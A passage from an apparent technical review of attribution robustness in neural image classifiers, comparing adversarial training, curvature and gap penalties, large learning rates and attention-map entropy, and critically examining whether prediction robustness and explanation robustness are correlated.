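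The other penalty weights the change in each pixel's score. For a pixel with original score gᵢ and change Δᵢ, the penalty is |Δᵢ| if the change and the score have opposite signs, and |gᵢ · Δᵢ| if they have the same sign. Sarkar and colleagues reasoned that a perturbation may safely strengthen a pixel's existing role but should not weaken it, and that changes to important pixels matter more.

For a pixel with a score of 0.5, the penalty is 0.1 for a fall of 0.1 and 0.05 for a rise of 0.1. For a pixel with a score of 0.01, the penalty for the same rise is only 0.001. A low-scoring pixel can therefore rise above many others with almost no penalty, which is one way an attack changes the ranking. The formula also mixes units, since doubling all the scores doubles the penalty for a fall but quadruples the penalty for a rise.

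To compute Δ, they treated the difference between two ordinary IG maps as equal to the IG from x to x′. The two generally differ for straight paths. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), the difference is (−1, 1), while the IG from x to x′ is (0.05, −0.05). Subtracting the two ordinary maps would detect such jumps. Sarkar and colleagues trained the network on perturbed images, as in adversarial training, and reported gains of about 3% to 9% in attribution robustness over earlier methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, Flower and GTSRB.

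Chen, Guo and colleagues, who had defined ranking thickness in 2022, built their loss directly on the gaps between scores. Their method, R2ET, adds two terms to the classification loss:

ℓ(x) − γ₁ · Σ (gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x)) + γ₂ · ‖H(x)‖.

The sum in R2ET's loss runs over every pair of a top-k feature i and another feature j. The loss uses the two parts of the earlier lower bound on thickness, which are the gap at x and the curvature that could close it nearby. R2ET doesn't need attacks during training. It also doesn't need to compute the k(d − k) gaps separately, because their sum equals (d − k) times the total score of the top features minus k times the total score of the rest. Most of the computation goes into the Hessian.

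R2ET targets the robustness of attributions. Its curvature term can indirectly make predictions more robust, but no term limits the model's slope, and the gap term may even increase it. If the scores are raw gradients, doubling the model's output doubles every gap without changing any label or rank. R2ET can't make a linear model's attribution ranking more robust, because no perturbation can reorder its saliency map.

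The 2026 bound from Bhusal and colleagues gives a reason to penalize both slope and curvature when a loss is meant to keep raw IG scores stable. If only the order of the scores needs to stay stable, the loss can concentrate on the gaps between scores and on what closes those gaps.

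## How adversarially trained models fare under attribution attacks

Adversarial training made IG maps more robust on every dataset that Chen, Wu and colleagues or Ivankay and colleagues tried, even though its loss contains no attributions. In 2020, Wang and colleagues also attacked saliency maps and found that the benefit for these maps depended on the attack and on how they measured the damage.

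### Four ways to train one network

They trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 in four ways: ordinary training, adversarial training, IG-NORM, and their own curvature penalty, SSR. They attacked 500 images with the top-k attack from Ghorbani et al. and the attack from Dombrowski et al., which pushes the attribution map towards a chosen target while keeping the model's outputs nearly constant. They use "saliency map" to mean the gradient multiplied by the input.

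Each number in the table combines results from attacks of 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixel levels. It is the area under a curve whose horizontal axis covers three doublings of attack size, so perfect overlap would score 3, and dividing a score by 3 gives the average overlap.

| Training | Cosine distance, top-k attack | Overlap, top-k attack | Cosine distance, target attack | Overlap, target attack | Accuracy |
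|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.49 | not listed |
| Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 1.04 | 82.9% |
| SSR | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 81.2% |
| IG-NORM | 0.12 | 1.55 | 0.03 | 2.56 | 49.5% |

Adversarial training lowered the cosine distance under both attacks, though by less than SSR did. It doubled the overlap under the target attack, but under the top-k attack the overlap fell from 0.51 to 0.43. With k set to 20, this means that 2.9 of the top 20 pixels survived instead of 3.4. The difference is small and the tables give no margins of error, so the safer reading is that adversarial training did nothing to protect the top pixels from an attack aimed at them. Rank correlation improved under both attacks, but the map's centre of mass moved further under both. IG improved more clearly. Under the top-k attack, its cosine distance fell from 0.60 to 0.36 and its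 overlap rose from 0.84 to 1.03.

The overlap figures are open to doubt. The formula that Wang and colleagues print for overlap adds up the perturbed map's scores on the original top 20 pixels, as a share of the whole map, rather than counting shared pixels. In addition, Uniform Gradient, a variant of SmoothGrad with uniform noise, has an overlap between 2.94 and 2.98 after every kind of training, even though its cosine distance under the top-k attack with ordinary training (0.67) is almost as high as the saliency map's.

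The adversarial training was also mild, with perturbations of l_2 length at most 0.25. With pixel values from 0 to 1, an attack that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 2 levels has an l_2 length of 0.43, and one that changes every value by 16 levels has a length of 3.5. Every attribution attack could therefore use larger perturbations than the network had trained on. Wang and colleagues noticed that the settings of adversarial training influenced the robustness of the attributions.

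IG-NORM had by far the most stable maps, but its accuracy was only 49.5%, so it is a poor test of whether a loss can stabilize the maps of a useful classifier. Wang and colleagues found it sensitive to the initial weights and slow to converge, and they reported the best of several attempts. Each epoch took 0.44 hours, against 0.24 for adversarial training and 0.18 for SSR. Comparing SSR with adversarial training is fairer because their accuracies are close.

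The accuracies in the table are for clean images (the caption calls them training accuracies). Without accuracy under attack, we can't tell how robust the adversarially trained network's predictions were, or whether SSR protected predictions at all.

The effect of adversarial training on attribution robustness may also depend on dataset size. In 2024, Kamath, Mittal and colleagues reported in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions* that adversarially trained models had more robust attributions on smaller datasets but not on larger ones. This is hard to reconcile with the large gain in overlap that Ivankay and colleagues found on Restricted ImageNet. That dataset's small number of classes and the choice of metric could each explain part of the difference.

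### A large learning rate as an alternative

A more recent comparison comes from Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They trained networks from scratch on Imagenette, a subset of ImageNet with ten classes, and on two datasets of smaller images. Their sensitivity measure rescales both maps to length 1 and searches for the neighbour whose map has turned furthest:

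R(x) = max over x′ in the ball of ‖ g(x)/‖g(x)‖₂ − g(x′)/‖g(x′)‖₂ ‖₂ = 2 sin(α/2),

where α is the largest angle between the two maps. R runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. The attack also has a very small penalty on changes in the log-probabilities. The attribution g is the gradient of the predicted class's negative log-probability, not of its logit.

The table gives the average R of saliency maps over 500 images for a ResNet-50 on Imagenette, first under attack and then under random perturbations. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) trains against the worst small change to the weights rather than to the input.

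| Training | Clean accuracy | R under attack | R, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SAM | 79% | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Softplus swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 0.13 |

An R of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, 0.21 to 12 degrees and 0.10 to 6 degrees. Adversarial training therefore cut the angle to a third, and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a large learning rate cut it to a sixth. The large learning rate added no computation, while the gradient penalty made training about four times slower.

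Adversarial training and the large learning rate each lowered the average R of saliency maps on all six combinations of network and dataset. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, R fell from 0.35 to 0.18 with adversarial training and to 0.24 with the large learning rate. For a small transformer on the same images, it fell from 0.29 to 0.25 with adversarial training and to 0.15 with the large learning rate. On both CIFAR-10 networks, adversarial training made IG maps more stable, while the large learning rate made them slightly less stable.

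### Why the learning rate matters

The explanation has two links, one from the learning rate to the weights and another from the weights to the input. For the first, take a single weight w with loss ½cw², where c is the curvature. A gradient step with learning rate η multiplies w by 1 − ηc. The weight settles only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires

c < 2/η.

SGD with a large learning rate therefore cannot settle in a sharply curved minimum. Mehrpanah and colleagues rely on a similar result for whole networks, which limits the total curvature of the loss with respect to the weights to about 2/η near the end of training, where η is the learning rate. They raised the learning rate for ResNet-50 from 0.005 to 0.5, which lowers the limit from 400 to 4.

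The second link is easiest to see in the first layer. Let the layer compute u = Wx + b, and let q be the gradient of a logit z with respect to u. Then

∂z/∂W = q·xᵀ and ∂z/∂x = Wᵀ·q,

and hence

‖∂z/∂x‖₂ ≤ (‖W‖ / ‖x‖₂) · ‖∂z/∂W‖_F.

If small changes to the weights hardly affect the logit, small changes to the input hardly affect it either, unless W is large compared with x. The same reasoning applies at every layer. Logit gradients with small norm in turn imply low curvature of the loss within a linear region, by the closed form of Singla and colleagues.

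Mehrpanah and colleagues derived their Proposition 1 from these links. It states that a larger learning rate lowers, on average, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, but their proof only shows that it lowers an upper bound. They write the curvature as this bound minus a shortfall, and argue that the shortfall also shrinks as the learning rate rises. But a smaller shortfall means more curvature, which works against the conclusion. For example, if the bound fell from 400 to 4 and the shortfall from 398 to 1, the curvature would rise from 2 to 3.

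The experiments support the mechanism better than the proof does. On a small MNIST network, higher learning rates progressively lowered sensitivity, and the difference appeared well before training converged. On ResNet-50, very large learning rates raised the average sensitivity again.

The comparison with adversarial training is less even than it appears in the table. Mehrpanah and colleagues ran every competing method at the small learning rate because several diverged at larger ones. An adversarially trained network with a large learning rate would be a more informative comparison. Mehrpanah and colleagues also chose settings that favoured clean accuracy, which for ResNet-50 meant training with ε = 0.0001. The usual ε of 8/255 is more than 300 times as large. A network trained on such small perturbations may have little resistance to ordinary adversarial examples.

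Mehrpanah and colleagues criticized evaluations that use a single robustness metric or several correlated ones, citing Kamath and colleagues for the latter. Their own evaluation added clean accuracy, training time and the number of settings to tune, but not accuracy under attack. Their results therefore show that attributions can become more stable without adversarial training, but not how robust any of these networks' predictions were or whether that robustness improved at the same time.

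### A perfect score at 10% accuracy

The last row of the table shows that R alone can be misleading. Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in the ordinary network with Softplus at β = 1, without retraining. R fell to 0.00, but accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. For an input of 0, Softplus at β = 1 outputs 0.69 and ReLU outputs 0. Such shifts add up over fifty layers, so the network computes a different function. When they used Softplus from the start of training, the network could adapt to it and reached 75% accuracy with an R of 0.10.

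Dombrowski and colleagues proposed the swap only for computing attributions, with the ReLU network still making the predictions. The system's accuracy then stays at 77%, but the attribution map explains a function that can no longer classify anything. This is a severe case of the faithfulness problem with smoothing.

In the same row, random perturbations gave the collapsed network an R of 0.13, while the attack, which searches for the worst case, found 0.00. Random perturbations also turned the map further than the attack did in each of the last four rows. A maximum over a ball can't be smaller than the average over the same ball, so either the random perturbations were larger or the attack missed nearby inputs that turn the map much further.

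With these settings, the attack could plausibly have missed perturbations that change the attributions. It took ten steps of size 0.01 in a ball of radius 1. It also followed the second derivatives of the log-probabilities, which in a ReLU network come only from the softmax and carry no information about the borders where the gradient jumps. The attack therefore doesn't account for one of the main sources of instability, though Mehrpanah and colleagues see an advantage in not needing a Softplus copy of the network during the attack.

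An attack that works well on the ordinary network and poorly on the flatter ones exaggerates the difference between them. The difference is smaller under random perturbations: 0.23 for ordinary training, 0.19 for adversarial training and 0.15 for the large learning rate. The flatter networks do better under both tests, so the benefit is probably real, but the sixfold gain in the worst case needs to be confirmed with a stronger attack.

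### Attention maps

Transformers allow another kind of attribution, based on attention weights. ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts an image into patches, and each of its attention layers computes weights over all the patches for every patch. A softmax makes these weights positive and scales them to sum to 1. Many researchers display the weights as a map of which parts of the image are important to the model. Since the map isn't a gradient, the link between low curvature and stability does not apply to it.

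Mehrpanah and colleagues tied the stability of such maps to entropy, which measures how evenly the weights are spread. With two patches, the map can jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a distance of 1.41. If the layer's entropy never falls below 0.673, both weights must stay between 0.4 and 0.6, and no two maps can be more than 0.28 apart. At the maximum entropy, all weights are equal and the map cannot change at all. They state in Proposition 2 that, in general, the higher the minimum entropy, the less the map can move. Like the Lipschitz bounds, this is an upper limit, and the map may move much less.

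A large learning rate lowers the entropy of the attention weights, which should be high. It enlarges the weight matrices that produce the attention scores, so the softmax concentrates on fewer patches. The table shows results for ViT-B/16 on Imagenette. The raw map comes from the final layer, the mean map averages all layers, and attention rollout combines the layers by multiplying their attention weights.

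| Training | Raw, R | Mean, R | Rollout, R | Average entropy (maximum 5.27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 5.26 |
| Adversarial training | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 5.27 |
| Large learning rate | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 5.03 |

The large learning rate made the same architecture's saliency maps more stable (0.07 against 0.11), but it nearly tripled the sensitivity of attention rollout. Adversarial training helped slightly. Across five attention-based methods and three datasets, it lowered the average sensitivity in 12 of 15 cases, so the claim that robustness methods often fail to transfer to attention applies much more to the large learning rate than to adversarial training.

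However, the stability of the first two rows means little, because their attention weights are almost uniform, with an entropy of 5.26 out of 5.27. A nearly flat map is hard to change because it barely distinguishes one patch from another. The large learning rate produced more concentrated maps, which are more informative if they are faithful but could also change more.

To test whether normalization was the obstacle, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced the softmax with a function that doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. The large learning rate then lowered the sensitivity of the raw maps from 0.47 to 0.33 and that of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17. This supports their diagnosis, but the change is an unconvincing remedy. The improved raw maps were still less stable than the ordinary softmax maps (0.14), and adversarial training achieved a lower sensitivity on the raw maps (0.17). Maps that combine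 attention with gradients became less stable (0.73 to 1.01). The gains also appeared only with one activation function, GELU, which remains unexplained.

### Why the maps look cleaner

Adversarially trained networks are also known for saliency maps that look better, with most pixels near zero and the rest tending to follow the object. Sparsity is a property of a single map, so it is separate from attribution robustness, which depends on how much the maps of two inputs differ.

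Chalasani and colleagues explained the sparsity for one-layer models in 2020. As in their equivalence theorem, the loss is ψ(−y · (w·x)) with ψ convex and nondecreasing, and the attacker may change each feature by up to ε. The worst perturbation is −y · ε · sign(wᵢ) in every feature. With a learning rate of 1, an SGD step on the perturbed example changes the weight by

Δwᵢ = ψ′ · (y·xᵢ − ε · sign(wᵢ)).

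The features are centred so that y·xᵢ has the same average aᵢ in both classes. This average is the strength of the feature, meaning how well it predicts the label. Suppose feature i is independent of the others once the label is known. Then

E[ sign(wᵢ) · Δwᵢ ] ≤ E[ψ′] · ( sign(wᵢ) · aᵢ − ε ).

The left side is the average growth of the weight away from zero. The relation is an inequality because ψ′ is largest on the examples where the feature supports the correct label least. If ε exceeds |aᵢ|, the right side is negative and the weight shrinks on average. For example, with ε = 0.1, the weight on a feature of strength 0.02 shrinks at an average rate of at least 0.08 · E[ψ′], while the weight on a feature of strength 0.3 can still grow. In ordinary training ε is zero, so the bound allows a weak feature to keep a weight of the right sign. The full theorem extends this to groups of features.

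In a one-layer model, each IG score is proportional to wᵢ · (xᵢ − bᵢ), so weights near zero give scores near zero. The theorem describes an average training step, not the final weights, but it explains the direction of the effect. The saliency map of a linear score is w at every input, so it is perfectly stable even before adversarial training removes the weak features, and training makes it sparser without making it more stable.

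Chalasani and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and logistic regression on two tabular datasets about mushrooms and spam. They measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 0 when all scores are equal and close to 1 when a single feature has nearly all of the attribution. In every experiment, they found an ε that made attributions sparser with little or no loss of clean accuracy, both for IG and for DeepSHAP, an approximation of Shapley values for deep networks. An ordinary l_1 penalty on the weights worked almost as well for logistic regression but much less well for the convolutional networks, so sparse weights do not fully explain the effect in deep networks.

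In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) traced the sparsity of these saliency maps to the gradient. To first order, the damage from an l_∞ attack grows with the l_1 norm of the gradient. For a given l_2 norm, the l_1 norm is smallest when the gradient is concentrated on a single pixel. Training against l_∞ attacks therefore favours gradients concentrated in a few large entries, just as an l_1 penalty on weights favours a few large weights.

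They proved a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks. Their objective adds two terms to the ordinary loss: the largest harmful change in the score within the ball, and weight decay. They let the number of examples n and the number of hidden units grow while ε and the weight decay shrink at matched rates, for example both as n^(−1/3) with n hidden units. Some sequence of the trained networks then approaches a classifier that has the lowest achievable expected loss and, among all classifiers with that loss, minimizes

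E[ ‖∇f(x)‖₁ ] + α · C(f),

where C(f) is the smallest weight-decay cost at which a two-layer network, possibly infinitely wide, can compute f, and α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to ε. The objective is a close relative of adversarial training and of TRADES, and not the method of Mądry and colleagues itself.

Lunk and colleagues also measured ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10, with five random seeds per setting, and ResNet-50 models that another group had trained on ImageNet. Training against l_∞ attacks lowered the average l_1 norm of the gradient and raised the share of entries below a fixed threshold, even when the attack budget was so small that clean accuracy barely changed. Shrinking the whole gradient would also raise that share, but the Hoyer measure, which compares the l_1 and l_2 norms and so does not depend on scale, rose too. Neither weight decay nor training against l_2 attacks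 raised the Hoyer measure, which is good evidence that the shape of the l_∞ ball is responsible.

This explanation fits Wang, Fredrikson and Datta's 2021 account, in which the saliency map of a robust model resembles the normal of the nearest decision boundary. On a toy dataset with two features, Lunk and colleagues found that ordinary training produced a wildly oscillating boundary, while adversarial training produced one with stretches parallel to the axes. The normal of such a stretch has a single non-zero entry, so a saliency map that resembles it is sparse. But their proof assumes that the attribution is robust, so it can't explain where the robustness comes from.

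Neither account implies that a clean map is stable. The saliency map of min(x₁, x₂) is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), which is as sparse as possible, but it jumps from one to the other at the diagonal x₁ = x₂. The smoothed function x₁ − softplus_β(x₁ − x₂) has a stable map for small β, with two positive entries that always sum to 1. Its gradient therefore has an l_1 norm of 1 everywhere, like the original's, so the l_1 penalty does not favour the stable function.

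### Large pretrained models and language models

There is less evidence for larger models. Wang and colleagues attacked attributions on ImageNet only for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, and compared training methods only on CIFAR-10. Lunk and colleagues used pretrained ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained, but they reported accuracy, gradient norms and sparsity, which do not measure how much an attribution map changes under an attribution attack. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained all their networks from scratch and left ImageNet and pretrained transformers to future work. Their alternative to softmax attention cannot reuse pretrained weights, so it would not help owners of existing models.

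None of these experiments involves a language model, and the results do not carry over easily. Pixels can be perturbed within a small l_p ball, but words cannot, so an attacker would have to replace words or perturb their embeddings. The entropy argument for attention also depends on a fixed number of tokens, as in an image cut into equal patches. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is unbounded when the length varies, as it does in text.

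## Evidence that the two kinds of robustness come apart

Adversarial training has usually made attributions more robust, though how much varies with the attack, the metric and the network. Some researchers concluded that prediction robustness and attribution robustness are strongly correlated. Others have since trained networks in which one seems to change without the other, and one study found that adversarial training made attributions less stable. Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides measure changes in attributions differently.

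### The case for a strong correlation

The claim has its clearest theoretical basis in the work of Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*. They studied attacks that change the label while leaving the attribution map as it was. Earlier researchers had found these attacks not much harder than ordinary ones, but had compared only the maps for a single class. Boopathy and colleagues compared the maps for two classes, the true class y and the class r that the attack puts in its place:

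D = ½ · ( ‖g_y(x) − g_y(x′)‖₁ + ‖g_r(x) − g_r(x′)‖₁ ).

If the scores in each map add up to the output for that class, as they do for IG up to a constant, every successful attack satisfies

D ≥ ½ · ( f_y(x) − f_r(x) ).

This holds because the first norm is at least as large as the fall in f_y, the second is at least as large as the rise in f_r, and r can overtake y only if the fall and the rise together cover the gap between the two scores. If y scores 5 and r scores 1, a perturbation of any size that changes the label to r has a D of at least 2.

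This extends the link between IG and predictions that completeness provides, and it has the same limits because it applies to raw scores and supports inferences only from attributions to predictions. Suppose the true class scores min(x₁, x₂) and its rival always scores 0. The IG map changes by 2 in the l_1 norm between (1, 1.1) and (1.1, 1), so D = 1, twice the bound of 0.5. But the label stays the same, and no l_2 perturbation shorter than 1 could change it.

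Boopathy and colleagues added a training penalty based on D to the loss on clean images. Because a defender does not know which class r an attacker will choose, Boopathy and colleagues averaged D over all the wrong classes, weighted by the network's probabilities. They used class activation maps (CAMs), which weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer and also satisfy completeness. One version, Int, trains on the perturbation that changes the maps most, while the other, Int2, trains on the one that raises the loss most.

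They tested MNIST networks on 200 images with a 200-step PGD attack, and separately with an attack on the CAM of the true class. In both cases ε was 0.3.

| Training | Accuracy under attack | Kendall's rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | −0.09 |
| Adversarial | 89% | 0.86 |
| IG-NORM | 0.5% | 0.28 |
| Penalty on the true class's map only | 12.5% | 0.69 |
| Int | 79% | 0.91 |
| Int2 | 84.5% | 0.92 |

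The two columns broadly rise together. Boopathy and colleagues concluded that robust interpretation alone can make classification robust, given a proper discrepancy measure. However, their penalty also limits changes in the network's outputs. By completeness, the l_1 change in a class's map is at least the change in that class's output, so D can be small only if the outputs change little. In this respect the penalty resembles TRADES, which compares the outputs at x and x′ directly.

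The network trained with the one-class penalty is an exception to the correlation. Its map kept a rank correlation of 0.69 under attack, but its accuracy fell to 12.5%, close to chance for ten digits. The penalty applies only to the true class's map, so an attack can still raise another class's score.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Int and Int2 reached 27% and 29% accuracy under attack, compared with 17% for adversarial training. That baseline is weak, since Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% at the same ε in 2017, although they used a shorter attack.

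Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, made a broader version of the correlation claim, based on a theoretical analysis and a comparison of five training methods. They searched for the worst neighbour with a genetic algorithm, which recombines and mutates a population of perturbed images and favours those whose maps have changed most. The algorithm uses no gradients, so it works for any attribution method. On CIFAR-10, it found a max-sensitivity of 328, compared with 39 for random sampling with the same number of samples.

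Each cell below contains two averages over 100 images. The first is the largest lead that any wrong class gains over the true class within the ball, so a negative value means the label does not change. The second is the lowest Pearson correlation between the original map and a perturbed map with the same label. CelebA is a dataset of face photographs.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
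| Ordinary | 22.4 / 0.06 | 42.6 / 0.02 | 51.1 / 0.08 |
| Gradient penalty | 11.4 / 0.10 | 42.3 / 0.01 | 25.3 / 0.06 |
| Hessian penalty | 10.6 / 0.17 | 9.0 / 0.08 | 18.7 / 0.09 |
| Both penalties | 10.0 / 0.20 | 8.5 / 0.06 | 25.4 / 0.06 |
| Adversarial | −0.2 / 0.21 | −0.7 / 0.25 | −0.5 / 0.55 |

On MNIST, the measures of prediction and attribution robustness improve together. On the other two datasets, most of the association between them comes from the adversarially trained network. On CelebA, the gradient penalty halved the wrong class's lead over the correct class but did not improve the worst-case map correlation. Even the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an average worst-case correlation of 0.25. Huang and colleagues count two maps as inconsistent when their correlation is below 0.4, so by that threshold the network's attribution map typically became inconsistent even though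 its predicted label typically did not change.

They also estimated the share of the ball made up of inputs with the same label but an inconsistent map. On CelebA, the gradient penalty lowered the natural logarithm of this share from −21.6 to −70.2. These inputs became far rarer, but the worst one was no better. So whether the gradient penalty made these attributions more robust depends on whether the worst case or the typical case matters.

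The genetic algorithm also found the kind of attack that Boopathy and colleagues had argued is difficult. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, it changed the label while the map kept an average correlation of 0.85 with the original. The two results are compatible because a correlation compares a single pair of maps and ignores the size of the scores, whereas D compares raw scores for two classes.

### More robust predictions and a harder target

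In a later study, *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) used a targeted attack, which perturbs an image so that its map resembles that of a second image, the target. They measured the squared distance between the perturbed image's map and the target's map, averaged over pairs of images, at the start of the attack, when the perturbation is random, and again at the end. They counted a large final distance as robust because it means the attack failed to reach the target's map.

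The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of images, so they used a sample of 150 CIFAR-10 images, which gave 22,350 ordered pairs. To choose the sample, they sorted images into 10 clusters by their ResNet-18 features and took 15 from each cluster.

They then trained a small convolutional network with TRADES and raised the weight β (which they call α) on robust predictions. The losses below are in units of 10⁻⁷, and the last column is the share of the starting loss that the attack removed.

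| β | Accuracy under attack | Starting loss | Final loss | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.4 | 6.2 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 23.6% | 16.6 | 10.6 | 36% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 18.0 | 11.3 | 37% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 18.6 | 11.6 | 38% |

As accuracy under attack rose, the final loss almost doubled, but the starting loss, measured before any attack, rose by nearly as much. Chen and colleagues pointed out that the attack reduced the loss by more in absolute terms at β = 10 (7.1) than at β = 0 (4.2), and they considered it more successful for that reason. In relative terms, the attack became slightly less successful. Most of this small gain in robustness came with the first step to β = 0.5, and the gain shrank as accuracy under attack rose from 24% to 35%.

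A targeted loss depends on both how far apart the maps of different images are and how far a perturbation can move a map. Only the second is attribution robustness in the usual sense. Doubling all the scores quadruples both the starting loss and the final loss, although every heat map looks the same. Rescaling each map to a fixed total would remove this effect, but the loss would still depend on how sparse the maps are. Suppose two maps each spread a total score of 1 evenly over k pixels and have no pixels in common. The squared distance between them is 2/k, which is 0.02 for 100 pixels and 0.2 for 10. Adversarial training makes saliency maps sparser, which could by itself raise the starting loss.

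The final loss is still useful when the concern is a particular false map, such as one that directs a physician to the wrong part of an X-ray. But interpreting it requires a reference scale for each network, because the same remaining distance could separate two unrelated maps in one network and two almost identical maps in another.

### Training that changes only the attributions

Chen and colleagues then tried to change the attributions of adversarially trained networks without changing the robustness of their predictions. Their method, SEP, adds a term to the adversarial loss:

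ℓ(x′) + γ · ‖g(x + z) − g(x)‖₂²,

where x′ is the adversarial example and z is Gaussian noise. With a positive γ, the network learns maps that change little under noise. With a negative γ, the same term rewards maps that change a lot. They used 50,000 and −3,000 for the small CIFAR-10 network, with the gradient multiplied by the input as the attribution.

They also attacked the plain saliency maps of the same networks. Each of the last two columns in the table shows the starting loss, the final loss and the reduction.

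| Training | Accuracy under attack | Gradient × input | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 35.1% | 16.9 → 6.9 (59%) | 13.8 → 8.7 (37%) |
| Adversarial, change penalized | 35.3% | 3.6 → 1.3 (64%) | 3.1 → 1.9 (38%) |
| Adversarial, change rewarded | 34.9% | 19.0 → 7.6 (60%) | 15.1 → 9.5 (37%) |

Accuracy under attack barely changed, while the final loss varied by a factor of five or six. Chen and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness have no inherent relationship. They found the same pattern on other datasets and architectures. For example, a ResNet-18 on ImageNet had a final loss of 156 and an accuracy under attack of 17.6% with the penalty, compared with 905 and 17.4% with the reward.

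The labels on this result are odd, however, because the network that learned to keep its maps stable counts as the least robust, while the one that learned maps that change counts as the most robust. In the extreme case, a constant attribution is perfectly stable, but it is the same for the victim and the target, so its targeted loss is zero and it appears to have no robustness at all.

Chen and colleagues gave much the same explanation. They attributed the high final loss to the large distance at the start, and noted that networks whose maps highlight fewer pixels start further from the target. This is better evidence that the final loss measures something other than explanation robustness, though they took it as a finding about where that robustness comes from. On the saliency maps of the small network, the attack reduced the loss by 37% or 38% whichever way SEP had trained it. For a ResNet-18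 on CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the loss by 32% with adversarial training alone, 38% with the penalty and 40% with the reward, so both versions of SEP made the attack more effective.

The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the effect. Chen and colleagues write in the introduction that flattening the explanation loss lowers explanation robustness, but in the conclusion they write that it improves it. Both statements can be true if the first refers to the distance from a target and the second to how far the map moves. They didn't report how far the attacked map moved from the original, which is the measurement needed to decide between the two statements.

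Some of the accuracies are also doubtful. On Fashion-MNIST, the adversarially trained small network classified 63% of clean images correctly but 74% of attacked ones. An attack that finds the worst input in the ball cannot raise accuracy, because the ball includes the original image. The paper also gives two different final losses, 6.9 and 6.2, for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in the first row above.

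### Stable inputs, less stable outputs

A different objection comes from experiments by Bhusal and colleagues (2026), who compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, averaging results across 1,000 test images that every network classified correctly. Under Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged, the attribution maps of the adversarially trained networks kept more of their structure on all three datasets. But their relative output stability (ROS), which divides the relative change in the map by the change in the logits, was worse.

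The third network in the table, "smoothed", is an adversarially trained network with an extra block. The block blurs the feature maps after the first convolutional or residual block, recombines their channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. This is meant to remove rapid fluctuations that would otherwise reach the gradient. Lower values of ROS are better.

| Dataset and attribution | Ordinary | Adversarial | Smoothed |
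|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, saliency map | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, IG | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, saliency map | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, IG | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| Imagenette, saliency map | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Imagenette, IG | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training raised ROS in all six rows, by between 1% and 27%. Smoothing lowered it again in each row, though only from 2.55 to 2.54 for CIFAR-10 saliency maps, and never below the value for ordinary training. Smoothing reduced accuracy under attack only slightly, from 54.3% to 53.9% on CIFAR-10. The Imagenette networks provide little evidence about robust predictions, because adversarial training raised their accuracy under attack to only 12.2%, and guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

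The smaller differences may be due to chance. Bhusal and colleagues gave no margins of error, but two of their filters are similar enough to provide a rough one. Their Gaussian filter is three cells wide, and their formula gives it a standard deviation of about 4.6 cells for Fashion-MNIST. Its nine weights therefore differ by less than 5%, which makes it almost identical to the mean filter they tested separately. Yet ROS for IG on Fashion-MNIST was 8.56 with one filter and 10.18 with the other. For saliency maps on Imagenette, the two filters gave 2.77 and 2.52, a larger gap than the 0.14 by which adversarial training had raised ROS. Adversarial training raised ROS for saliency maps on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by much more than the gaps between the filters there (0.39 and 0.05), so those rises are the most credible.

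A second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for IG on the smoothed CIFAR-10 network. If 4.16 is correct, IG was more stable on the smoothed network than on the ordinarily trained one.

### Could the denominator explain the rise?

ROS can also rise because its denominator, the change in the logits, has shrunk, and adversarial training is meant to reduce that change. For CIFAR-10 saliency maps, ROS rose from 2.33 to 2.55. If the maps' relative change stayed the same, a 9% smaller change in the logits would account for the whole rise. For Fashion-MNIST saliency maps, the change in the logits would need to be 16% smaller.

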